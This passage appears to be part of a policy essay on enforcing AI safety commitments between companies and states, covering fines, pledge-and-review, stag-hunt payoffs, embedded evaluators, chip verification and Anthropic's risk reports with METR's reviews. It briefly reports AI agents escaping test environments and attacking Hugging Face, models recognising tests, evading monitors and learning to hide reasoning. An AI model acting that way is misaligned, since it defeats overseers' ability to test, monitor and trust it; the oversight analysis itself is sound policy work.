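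The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French research group that helped organise the red lines campaign, has been among the sharper critics of what governments signed instead. CeSIA criticised the Paris Declaration's lack of enforcement power, and Stanciuc noted that the text also sets no shared limits on risk. Without such limits, no one can be shown to have crossed one and be penalised for it. CeSIA had made a similar complaint about the New Delhi summit in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint"), where it argued that companies can drop, bypass or ignore voluntary principles and called for a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to verify red lines.

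CeSIA's *Le Bon, la Brute et le Truand* reports that Anthropic abandoned its best-known commitment, which was never to train or deploy a model before showing that its safeguards were sufficient. No outside body had the authority to stop the company from changing its mind.

The criticism of the Paris text is largely fair, although some of the national authorities whose standards it relies on can impose fines.

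### Domestic law as the penalty

A country that controls access to a large market can punish a company without a treaty. Aguirre (2026) proposed national penalties of this kind in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. He called on every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and bar companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements from its market. Few governments have gone that far, but existing law already sets penalties for breaking some AI promises.

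The European Union's AI Act has the largest fines. Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which are presumed to pose systemic risk, must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains in detail how to do this. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

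The code itself imposes no fines, but signatories can use it to show that they are obeying the Act. A company that doesn't sign the code, or departs from it, has to show this another way. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to fine these developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion would risk a fine of €1.5 billion. The Commission can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. However, the Act may not cover a model that a developer uses only internally, because it mainly concerns models placed on that market.

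Governments can also weaken a penalty after creating it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying parts of the Act. CeSIA's *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* objected that companies could decide for themselves to exempt some of their systems from stricter rules. The proposal dealt mostly with high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, and left the duties on frontier models largely unchanged. Still, companies now know that the rules are open to lobbying.

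California took a different approach. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Companies promised essentially the same framework at the Seoul summit in 2024. The developer still writes the content, but if it breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also penalises failure to report serious safety incidents and false statements about catastrophic risk.

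A million dollars is very little compared with the cost of training a frontier model, let alone the profit from releasing one first, so it hardly changes the payoff from cheating in the game. A developer may also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore deters a company from secretly breaking its promise but lets it openly withdraw the promise, as Anthropic did with the commitment whose loss CeSIA lamented. The law also applies only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so a company that reaches the frontier with less computing is exempt.

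A federal law could override California's. *Le projet de loi sur la sécurité de l'IA proposé par Anthropic*, a French summary of a Politico story, describes a bill Anthropic has drafted for Congress. Under the bill, the federal government could block the release of a dangerous model, a much heavier penalty than California's, but only if the model could cause 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The bill might also prevent states from imposing stricter rules.

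Older consumer law can apply to a promise that no AI statute mentions. A company that advertises a safeguard it doesn't have may be deceiving its customers, which the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). A subpoena only demands evidence and does not mean that either company deceived anyone.

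The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. If it did find deception, it would probably seek an order binding the company's future conduct, then fine the company if it broke the order. Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. Waiting seven years for a fine would be far too long in an AI race, though the order itself can constrain a company much sooner.

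The FTC can also act against some deception of people abroad if important conduct took place in the United States. A foreign government can complain to the agency but cannot make it act. However, punishing companies for false promises gives them a reason to promise less, or to promise only to "support" testing "where appropriate". The enforcement school would not be surprised if compliance improved as promises became shallower.

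### Who would join, and who would punish

These laws bind companies, but binding the strongest states is much harder because they can decline to sign. Aguirre noted that at the United Nations in September, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The five governments that signed both the Call for Control and the Paris Declaration could agree on severe penalties among themselves, but the two countries with most of the frontier developers would still be outside the agreement.

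Penalties can also drive out members that have already joined. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30 per cent of it. The United States never ratified the treaty. Canada ratified it, fell far behind its target, and announced in 2011 that it was leaving, after its government estimated that meeting the target would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. Japan and Russia stayed in but took no target for the next period. The penalty was probably not the main reason for any of these decisions, but it could not force a country to comply if that country was free to leave or to refuse a new target.

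Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that a few committed states can start with a deep agreement and admit others later on its terms, which may lead to deeper cooperation than inviting everyone at the start. Scher and colleagues propose a similar plan, with the United States and China as the initial members of its council. But starting small works best when outsiders want what the members have. An outsider may do very well by racing ahead while the members hold back, so the founding group has to include the leaders in AI.

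Even members might not carry out the punishment. In the repeated game, a side that discovers cheating and abandons restraint also hurts itself, since its payoff falls from 3 to 1. Both sides would then do better to forgive and start again, and a side that expects forgiveness has less to fear from cheating. With many members, each would also prefer that others bear the cost of sanctions.

Chip restrictions give an idea of that cost. When the US government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. Within months the government had agreed to let sales resume in return for a share of the revenue, and in December it said it would allow exports of the more powerful H200 on similar terms. The government was protecting the American lead rather than punishing a broken promise, but a coalition that used chips as a sanction would face the same pressure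 from its own companies. Among countries that import AI, the European Union may be able to turn away an American model, but a small country whose hospitals and businesses depend on that model would mostly hurt itself by refusing it.

These difficulties do not refute Downs and colleagues, who claim only that states need a way to punish breaches if they want deep restraint that someone could profit from breaking. There may be no way to punish breaches of a promise between Washington and Beijing. The enforcement school would then expect that promise to stay shallow, however well both sides kept it.

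Chayes and Chayes still have a point about breaches that nobody intended. OpenAI did not choose to have its agents hack Hugging Face, so a heavier penalty could not have deterred that choice, although it might have led the company to build stronger barriers beforehand. Penalties for accidents can also discourage companies from reporting them. A developer that expects the FTC to use its incident report against it has a reason to disclose less, and other governments would then learn about the next escape later than they do now.

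## The case for outside checking, peer review and reputation

If fear of punishment makes a developer hide its accidents, it may be better to find out what went wrong and help the developer fix it. That is roughly the advice of Chayes and Chayes, whose 1993 article and 1995 book launched the managerial school. Its members favor encouraging compliance through reporting, review and practical help, and through each party's wish to look reliable to the others.

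### Why states break their word

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) admit that nobody can measure how well states keep their agreements in general. Iraq, for example, respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait, and no obvious formula turns that record into a compliance rate. Chayes and Chayes therefore adopt the working assumption that states generally comply, which they think is more useful than the opposite assumption because the latter leads people to look mainly for sanctions. Sanctions are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect, so governments seldom use them.

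The case for the assumption rests largely on how governments work. Officials don't have time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every rule, so they follow the rules unless circumstances have clearly changed. An official who wants to break a rule has to persuade colleagues. Negotiating a treaty also commits many agencies to the result. Before the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, the US State Department had to clear its position with nine other bodies, including NASA and the Office of Management and Budget.

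Chayes and Chayes blame most treaty breaches on vague wording, a lack of money or staff, and slow economic change. A fine cannot fix these problems, but clearer definitions, technical help and a realistic timetable might. The two scholars ask for a level of compliance that is "acceptable" given what the treaty protects, rather than perfect compliance.

These explanations do not fit every case. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution was clearly worded and gave governments enough time to comply, but some still did not, and those with more political capacity complied no better.

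Promises about AI have all three problems. A promise to "support" evaluation can mean almost anything, few governments employ people who can test a frontier model, and new safeguards take time to build. But habit protects a rule only while circumstances stay much the same, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. A company can also drop a safety promise without clearing it with nine agencies. An "acceptable" level of compliance makes more sense for a pollutant, where one extra tonne does little harm, than for AI, where a single careless developer might cause a catastrophe.

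### One round of pledge and review

Pledge and review puts the managerial approach into practice. Each party sets its own promise, reports on it and lets others examine it. The 2015 Paris climate agreement, which is unrelated to the Paris Declaration on AI, has one of the most developed versions. A round has six steps, and AI already has rough counterparts for most of them.

1. A country sets its own climate target, normally every five years. Frontier developers do something similar when they write their safety frameworks. A government could also make a pledge on behalf of every developer in its territory.
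2. The country reports its emissions and its progress, usually every two years. The OECD's questionnaire does this job for AI. In an answer that appears in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI described testing its models with the American and British government institutes and with two independent evaluators, METR and Apollo Research.
3. A team of experts checks the report, asks for missing material and points out where the country could improve. It may not judge whether the target is ambitious enough. Government institutes and independent evaluators could review AI reports, and METR has already reviewed several of Anthropic's.
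4. Other countries send written questions and then ask more at a meeting, where the government has to answer in front of its peers. AI has no such meeting.
5. The climate secretariat publishes the experts' findings and the questions and answers. The public repository that the Paris Declaration promises could hold the AI equivalents.
6. The country sets its next target, which should go further than the last. AI developers revise their frameworks whenever they like, and they don't have to respond to what reviewers found.

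Suppose a government pledges that its developers will report every case in which a model escapes its test environment. Its first report lists three cases, but reviewers find a fourth in the developers' own logs, where one company had recorded it as a software fault. At the meeting, another government asks why it was missing. The company had thought that a four-minute escape didn't count, so the parties agree on a definition and use it in the next pledge. The review has given them a shared understanding of the promise without anyone being fined. At the Security Council's AI meeting in September, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called for such a common definition of incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

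A two-year cycle would be far too slow for AI. According to The Decoder, a legal framework that Anthropic proposed in 2026 would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months and tell a government agency about serious security incidents within 15 days. An international review could follow the same timetable, though the reviewers would need to be permanent staff instead of experts who visit for a week.

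The procedure depends on parties caring what the others think of them. Xinyuan Dai, a political scientist, notes that scholars commonly see international institutions as providing information about compliance, which lets states reciprocate good behaviour and adjust one another's reputations. Reputation may work faster on companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking Anthropic's new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which of the company's safety practices had attracted them. After a few such messages, he says, those employers almost always took more interest in the practice. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, and it concerns firms competing for the same few thousand people, whereas no comparable labour market connects the American and Chinese governments.

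### The AI race as a stag hunt

Outside checking helps most when parties want to keep a promise and hold back only because they distrust each other. Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that the AI race is such a case. They see one race between companies and a larger one between Washington and Beijing, which the American companies cite as their main argument against binding regulation.

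They compare both races to a stag hunt, after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a poor but certain meal, but then the others go hungry. Every hunter would rather have the stag, and leaves only for fear that someone else will leave first.

In the AI version, to "pace" means to develop AI slowly enough to make it safe. The numbers below are one side's payoffs.

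| | The other side paces | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| This side paces | 4 | 0 |
| This side races | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability, in this side's judgement, that the other will pace. Pacing is worth 4p on average. Racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), which comes to 2 + p. So pacing is the better choice only if

4p > 2 + p, and therefore p > 2/3.

A government that sees a 60 per cent chance that the other side will pace should race, because racing is worth 2.6 to it and pacing 2.4, even though it would like both sides to pace. At 80 per cent it should pace, because pacing is then worth 3.2 and racing 2.8. Each side also has to trust the other. Washington's estimate of what Beijing will do depends on what it thinks Beijing expects of Washington, so a secret intelligence report that reassures only one of them may not be enough.

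Checking can also reduce the harm from misplaced trust. If inspectors warn a side early that it has been pacing alone, it can start racing again before it falls far behind. Suppose this raises its payoff from 0 to 1. Its expected payoff from pacing is then 1 + 3p, and the probability p that the other side also paces needs to be only one half, rather than two thirds, for pacing to be worthwhile.

None of this works in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p however high p is. Even a side that is certain the other will pace does better by racing, 5 to 4. Inspectors still help, but only by shortening the time before the other side retaliates, and the agreement again depends on the threat of punishment.

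Whether the players are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends partly on how dangerous they think a race would be. Suppose that winning alone is worth 6 if all goes well and 0 if the rushed model causes a disaster, and that the other payoffs stay the same. A player who puts the chance of disaster at one in two values racing alone at 3 and is in a stag hunt, while one who puts it at one in six values racing alone at 5 and is in a prisoner's dilemma. The game changes when the perceived chance of disaster is one in three. Landemore and Tang assume that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader, but a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated will not see the race as a stag hunt, and inspections cannot make it safe for a rival to trust that government.

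For this reason, evidence about danger may matter as much as evidence about compliance. Amodei says the attack on Hugging Face was one of the two things that convinced him companies should slow down. A published account of an accident can therefore change how worthwhile a rival thinks racing is, as well as what it knows about the company that had the accident.

### What evaluators can see from inside

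On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. He cited bank supervisors, some of whom work alongside the staff of the banks they oversee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge within hours.

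Until recently, evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Models also increasingly detect tests, and may behave better as a result. Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI told TechCrunch that evaluators with access to versions saved during training could find out when a worrying behaviour first appeared (summarised in Ukrainian in Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки*). Other evaluators told TechCrunch that they wanted their terms settled, ideally in law, so they would know whether they were independent overseers or just suppliers.

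Anthropic acted first. According to its 2026 publication *An update on independent evaluators*, a team from METR, a non-profit, had begun work with employee-like access by 15 October and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially.

OpenAI's version, announced on 16 November, is narrower. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the company's controls (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of the company's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire will study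 the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups really seem able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

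The publication rules are better than the access rules. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can publish what an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can also report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, so readers can at least tell where the gaps are. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but concludes that it falls short of what Altman had pledged. OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the September agreement at the White House rather than Altman's pledge.

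### Institutes, incident reports and whistleblowers

Governments have their own evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, work with developers under voluntary agreements such as those described in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). A foreign government may trust such an institute more than a company's contractor, or less if it suspects the institute of protecting one of its own country's companies. In 2024, ten governments and regional bodies, not including China, formed an international network of these institutes.

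Incident reports show what has gone wrong. Some national laws require them, and the United States and China have taken steps towards a hotline for AI incidents. At the United Nations, Altman asked for faster reporting, while Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, suggested that companies should have to share the complete record of what an AI agent did. A company chooses what goes into a summary, so the full record would help outsiders much more, though it could also teach attackers.

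Employees know things that reports leave out. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well because they have strong precedents and can test many kinds of claim. They could reveal a secret training run that inspectors had no reason to look for. But someone who exposes a secret state project probably risks prison, and the risk varies by country, so one side may learn more than the other.

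### Counting chips and watching data centres

A state can count another state's AI chips even if it doubts everything that state says. Frontier models need large numbers of specialised chips, and one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately, because it needs access more than new technology.

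A chip could also confirm its own location by exchanging signals with servers around the world, because the delay would show roughly how far it was from each one. But the chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracts that key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder. A data centre could log its work, and inspectors could re-run parts of it to see whether the results match, but they would need a computer that both sides trust with their secrets. Another method limits how much data can flow between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join thousands of others to train a large model. Such limits would need only minor changes to existing technology. Without them, a determined state might spread one training run over many small sites.

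The most ambitious proposal is to attach a tamper-proof processor to every AI chip to record or restrict what the chip does. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one version could be ready to add to existing chips in under two years. Experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagreed widely about whether hardware checks could be good enough for use between states. Optimists thought developing them would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists thought it was impossible.

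| Method | What it can show | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies | How models behave during training and internal use | In use at Anthropic, and more narrowly at OpenAI |
| Government institutes | What a model can do, if the developer submits it | In use, mostly by voluntary agreement |
| Incident reports | Accidents and attacks | In use under some national laws, without a common definition |
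| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden projects and false reports | Possible now, with uneven legal protection |
| Inspectors in data centres | The number and location of declared chips | Technically possible now, but no AI agreement provides for them |
| Location checks built into chips | Whether a chip has moved | Need better protection against tampering |
| Checks on what chips compute | Whether a large training run is under way | Mostly need years of development |

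### Can a company's evaluators reassure a rival?

Landemore and Tang doubt that the September pledges can provide the assurance they think is needed. In their view, a laboratory cannot reassure a competitor, let alone a foreign government, by bringing in evaluators who judge it by its own risk thresholds. They want a witness that every party finds credible, and propose a global citizens' assembly.

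The stag hunt gives an idea of how reliable an evaluator has to be. Suppose a rival thinks a developer is equally likely to be pacing or secretly racing, and the evaluator never raises a false alarm and catches a racing developer with probability d. After a clean report, the probability that the developer is pacing is 1/(2 − d). If d is 10 per cent, a clean report raises the rival's confidence that the developer is pacing from 50 to only 53 per cent. If d is 50 per cent, confidence rises to two thirds, the level at which pacing and racing are equally good for the rival. If d is 80 per cent, it rises to 83 per cent. For pacing to be the rival's better choice, the evaluator must therefore be more likely than not to catch cheating. The rival must also believe this, and an evaluator who cannot read internal messages may struggle to convince it.

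The objection is weaker than it seems between American companies, because METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and each can judge from experience how thorough METR is. Anthropic's proposed framework would go further by requiring evaluators to have no financial ties to the developer, and a rating and assignment system would stop companies from choosing a lenient one. That would address the conflict of interest, but Beijing would still have to rely on an American evaluator assigned through an American system.

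A simpler answer to the complaint about thresholds is for evaluators to publish what they measured as well as whether the company passed. A foreign government can then apply its own threshold to a figure such as how often a model evaded its monitors, unless the company has removed that figure as confidential.

Rival states could also take part in the checking. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, international inspectors make routine visits and can carry out special inspections, so no state has to rely on auditors chosen by another. For AI, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests putting two security processors on each chip, one from each bloc, and locking the chip if their outputs disagree. Each side would then need to trust only its own processor and the casing that protects the comparison. Overseers from each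 bloc would watch the factories, and testers would take apart one device in a thousand. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the testers would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. If someone had tampered with only 100, the chance would be under 10 per cent, and a thief might need just one tampered device to steal a model.

States could also have a model tested without handing it over. Some recent chips can run a test approved by both sides on a model that only one side can see, and reveal only the result. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that this protection would probably not withstand every attack by a state, and suggests that rivals jointly build and guard data centres for the most sensitive work.

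Even these arrangements cover only the chips and sites that inspectors know about. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to search for the rest, as they do for secret nuclear programmes. Joint inspections and shared data centres would also take years to set up, which is a good reason to start before a treaty exists. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to start preparing verification measures.

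## The case for having to give public reasons

Evaluators can measure how often a model evades its monitors, but someone still has to argue that the risk of releasing it is acceptable. Several political theorists think that having to make such an argument publicly can restrain even a party that nobody can punish, because the party then faces pressure to act consistently with what it said.

### Arguing and bargaining

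In *"Let's Argue!"* (2000), the German political scientist Thomas Risse distinguished bargaining from arguing. Governments that bargain treat their own aims as fixed and trade threats and promises. In an argument, they are prepared to change their minds, and they can challenge the facts another government cites, the principle behind its demand, or whether it means what it says.

States and developers can bargain, for example by offering to sell chips if the other side stops a training run, but they can also argue about whether a claim is true. If a developer says its model can't help anyone build a weapon, a critic can ask whether the model detected that it was being tested, and a larger quota of chips would not answer that question.

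One of Risse's examples is German reunification. In May 1990 President George H. W. Bush asked Mikhail Gorbachev whether the Helsinki Final Act, which the Soviet Union had signed in 1975, allowed every state to choose its own alliances, and therefore a united Germany to stay in NATO. Gorbachev agreed, to the dismay of his own advisers. Risse treats this as persuasion. The Soviet Union also badly needed Western credit, so bargaining probably contributed, but Gorbachev could not easily reject a principle that his own country had agreed to. Risse adds that arguing works best between parties with some shared background, which rival political cultures may lack.

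The social theorist Jon Elster argues that the reasons people give in public can constrain them even if they don't believe those reasons, an effect he calls "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". In *Deliberation and Constitution Making* (1998), he compared the convention that wrote the American constitution behind closed doors in 1787 with the French assembly that debated in public from 1789. Speakers with an audience could hardly admit to wanting something for themselves, so they appealed to the common good.

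Elster describes two constraints on speakers who have to give public reasons. They look like frauds if they drop a principle as soon as it becomes inconvenient, and they convince nobody with a principle that matches their interests exactly, so they have to pick one that partly goes against those interests. Suppose a developer urges its rivals to delay any model that can hack unfamiliar systems, mainly to slow them down. When it has such a model itself six months later, its staff and its rivals can quote its own argument back to it. But Elster also found that speakers were less willing to change their minds in front of a crowd.

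A duty to give reasons leaves open who is entitled to hear them. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane point out that an institution can be faithfully accountable to the wrong people or by the wrong standards. They want outsiders to be able to contest the terms of accountability, including who holds the institution to account, which standards they apply and whose interests count. This requires independent groups that can get information, interpret it and press for different terms.

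Buchanan and Keohane were writing about bodies such as the World Trade Organization, but AI raises the same problem. Oweke's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* describes cancer detection algorithms that misdiagnose patients across the Global South because their training data came from richer countries. Such a system could pass every test its developer had set, and patients would still need some way to object that those were the wrong tests.

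### Procedures for giving reasons

The mildest procedure is comply or explain. Since the early 1990s, companies listed in Britain have had to follow a code of corporate governance or tell their shareholders why they haven't. A company may let one person serve as both chair and chief executive, for example, if it explains why. *Corporate Governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) studied 245 companies between 1998 and 2004 and found that compliance rose, but that companies that departed from the code often gave stock explanations. The procedure works only if somebody reads the explanations and objects to bad ones. California's AI law uses a version of this procedure, requiring developers that change their safety frameworks to publish their reasons.

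A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring one from offshore oil operators after 167 people died on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988. The operator has to identify what could cause a major accident, show how it controls each hazard, and convince the regulator, which can reject the case. AI developers' risk reports resemble safety cases, but a developer generally doesn't need a regulator to accept its report before going ahead.

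Gráinne de Búrca, Keohane and Charles Sabel design a system around reason-giving in *Global Experimentalist Governance* (2014). It suits problems on which governments share a broad aim but nobody knows enough to write detailed rules. The parties agree on open-ended goals, pursue them in their own ways, then report their results and defend their choices to peers who tried something else. Periodically they use what they have learned to revise the shared goals as well as the methods, whereas pledge and review mostly compares a party's conduct with its own promise.

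One of De Búrca and colleagues' cases concerns dolphins that drowned in tuna nets in the eastern Pacific. Governments lowered the limit on deaths over time, gave each boat a share of it and put an observer on every large vessel. Crews worked out how to let dolphins escape, and a panel that included the industry and environmental groups reviewed the observers' reports. Annual deaths fell from more than 100,000 in the mid-1980s to fewer than 3,000 by the late 1990s. But the fleets were also under pressure from the United States, which was refusing to import tuna from countries whose boats killed too many dolphins. This kind of threat, which De Búrca and colleagues call a penalty default, makes the case weaker evidence that having to give public reasons can work alone.

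An AI version could start with the goal of keeping agents inside their test environments. One company might limit what its agents can reach, while another might use a second model to watch them. After six months, both would report how many agents had escaped, and the company with the worse record would have to explain why it hadn't copied the other's method. Developers already have plenty of freedom to choose their own methods, but, as with pledge and review, there is no meeting where they have to compare results and explain their choices.

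### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic's risk reports are probably the fullest trial of public reason-giving by an AI developer. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that the company's models posed a very low risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic published two reviews with the report, one by its own staff and one by METR.

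The following spring METR accepted another of Anthropic's conclusions but rejected its reasons. Anthropic had argued in February that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey of how its staff used them. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but it agreed because later evidence, including METR's own tests, supported it. It also expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

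Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it is 186 pages long, and Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic set out its argument about this risk in eight numbered claims, so a critic can point to the step that fails. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the third is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is very unlikely. Anthropic also listed weaknesses in the argument, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes. It included a review by Claude, but this is hardly an outside opinion because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

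METR responded in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

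This agreement is only partly reassuring. If the models are safe because their abilities are limited, the conclusion will stop being true as they improve, and Anthropic might not notice when that happens. The review was also light, based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither.

METR had far more to work with when it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks on the work with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though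 a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted this evidence on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether they mattered, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Still, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

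Brinsa also compares the public and private versions of the August report. In public, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it said this was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was a defensible reading of an uncertain number, but it conveyed more confidence than the company had.

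The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the assessment on 5 November, METR agreed that the July models had posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The announcement was in an amended S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. It may have been heading for that conclusion anyway, but investors can sue over a misleading S-1, so the company had good reason to be careful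 in what it wrote.

Anthropic therefore gave its fullest reasons to METR and a less detailed version to everyone else. METR could question those reasons and publish a verdict, but it saw only what Anthropic agreed to show it. Other readers could check little beyond METR's reasoning about benchmark scores. No foreign government had a right to ask anything, and nobody had to act on METR's findings.

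*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small, with about 35 employees, and too close to Anthropic to hold it to account. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. It refuses payment from developers but accepts free use of their models, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. Some evaluators have also worked for the companies they assess, so they know where to look for problems but may be reviewing their friends' work. Joe Benton, for example, left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, and explains in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety.

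After Gyges wrote in September, METR published two critical reviews that are hard to reconcile with the idea of a captive evaluator. The terms have also improved. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff began working inside Anthropic in October, and the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. But Gyges is right that Anthropic granted these terms and could withdraw them.

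### Is it only talk?

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can check it. A careful developer and a reckless one can both write that risk is low, so those words alone should not reassure a rival government.

Embarrassing details are more informative, because a company that wanted only to look safe would leave them out. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, picks out several of Anthropic's disclosures from August, including a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored. Anthropic also disclosed that it had exposed its models' written reasoning to pressure from grading, which can teach a model to hide its thinking.

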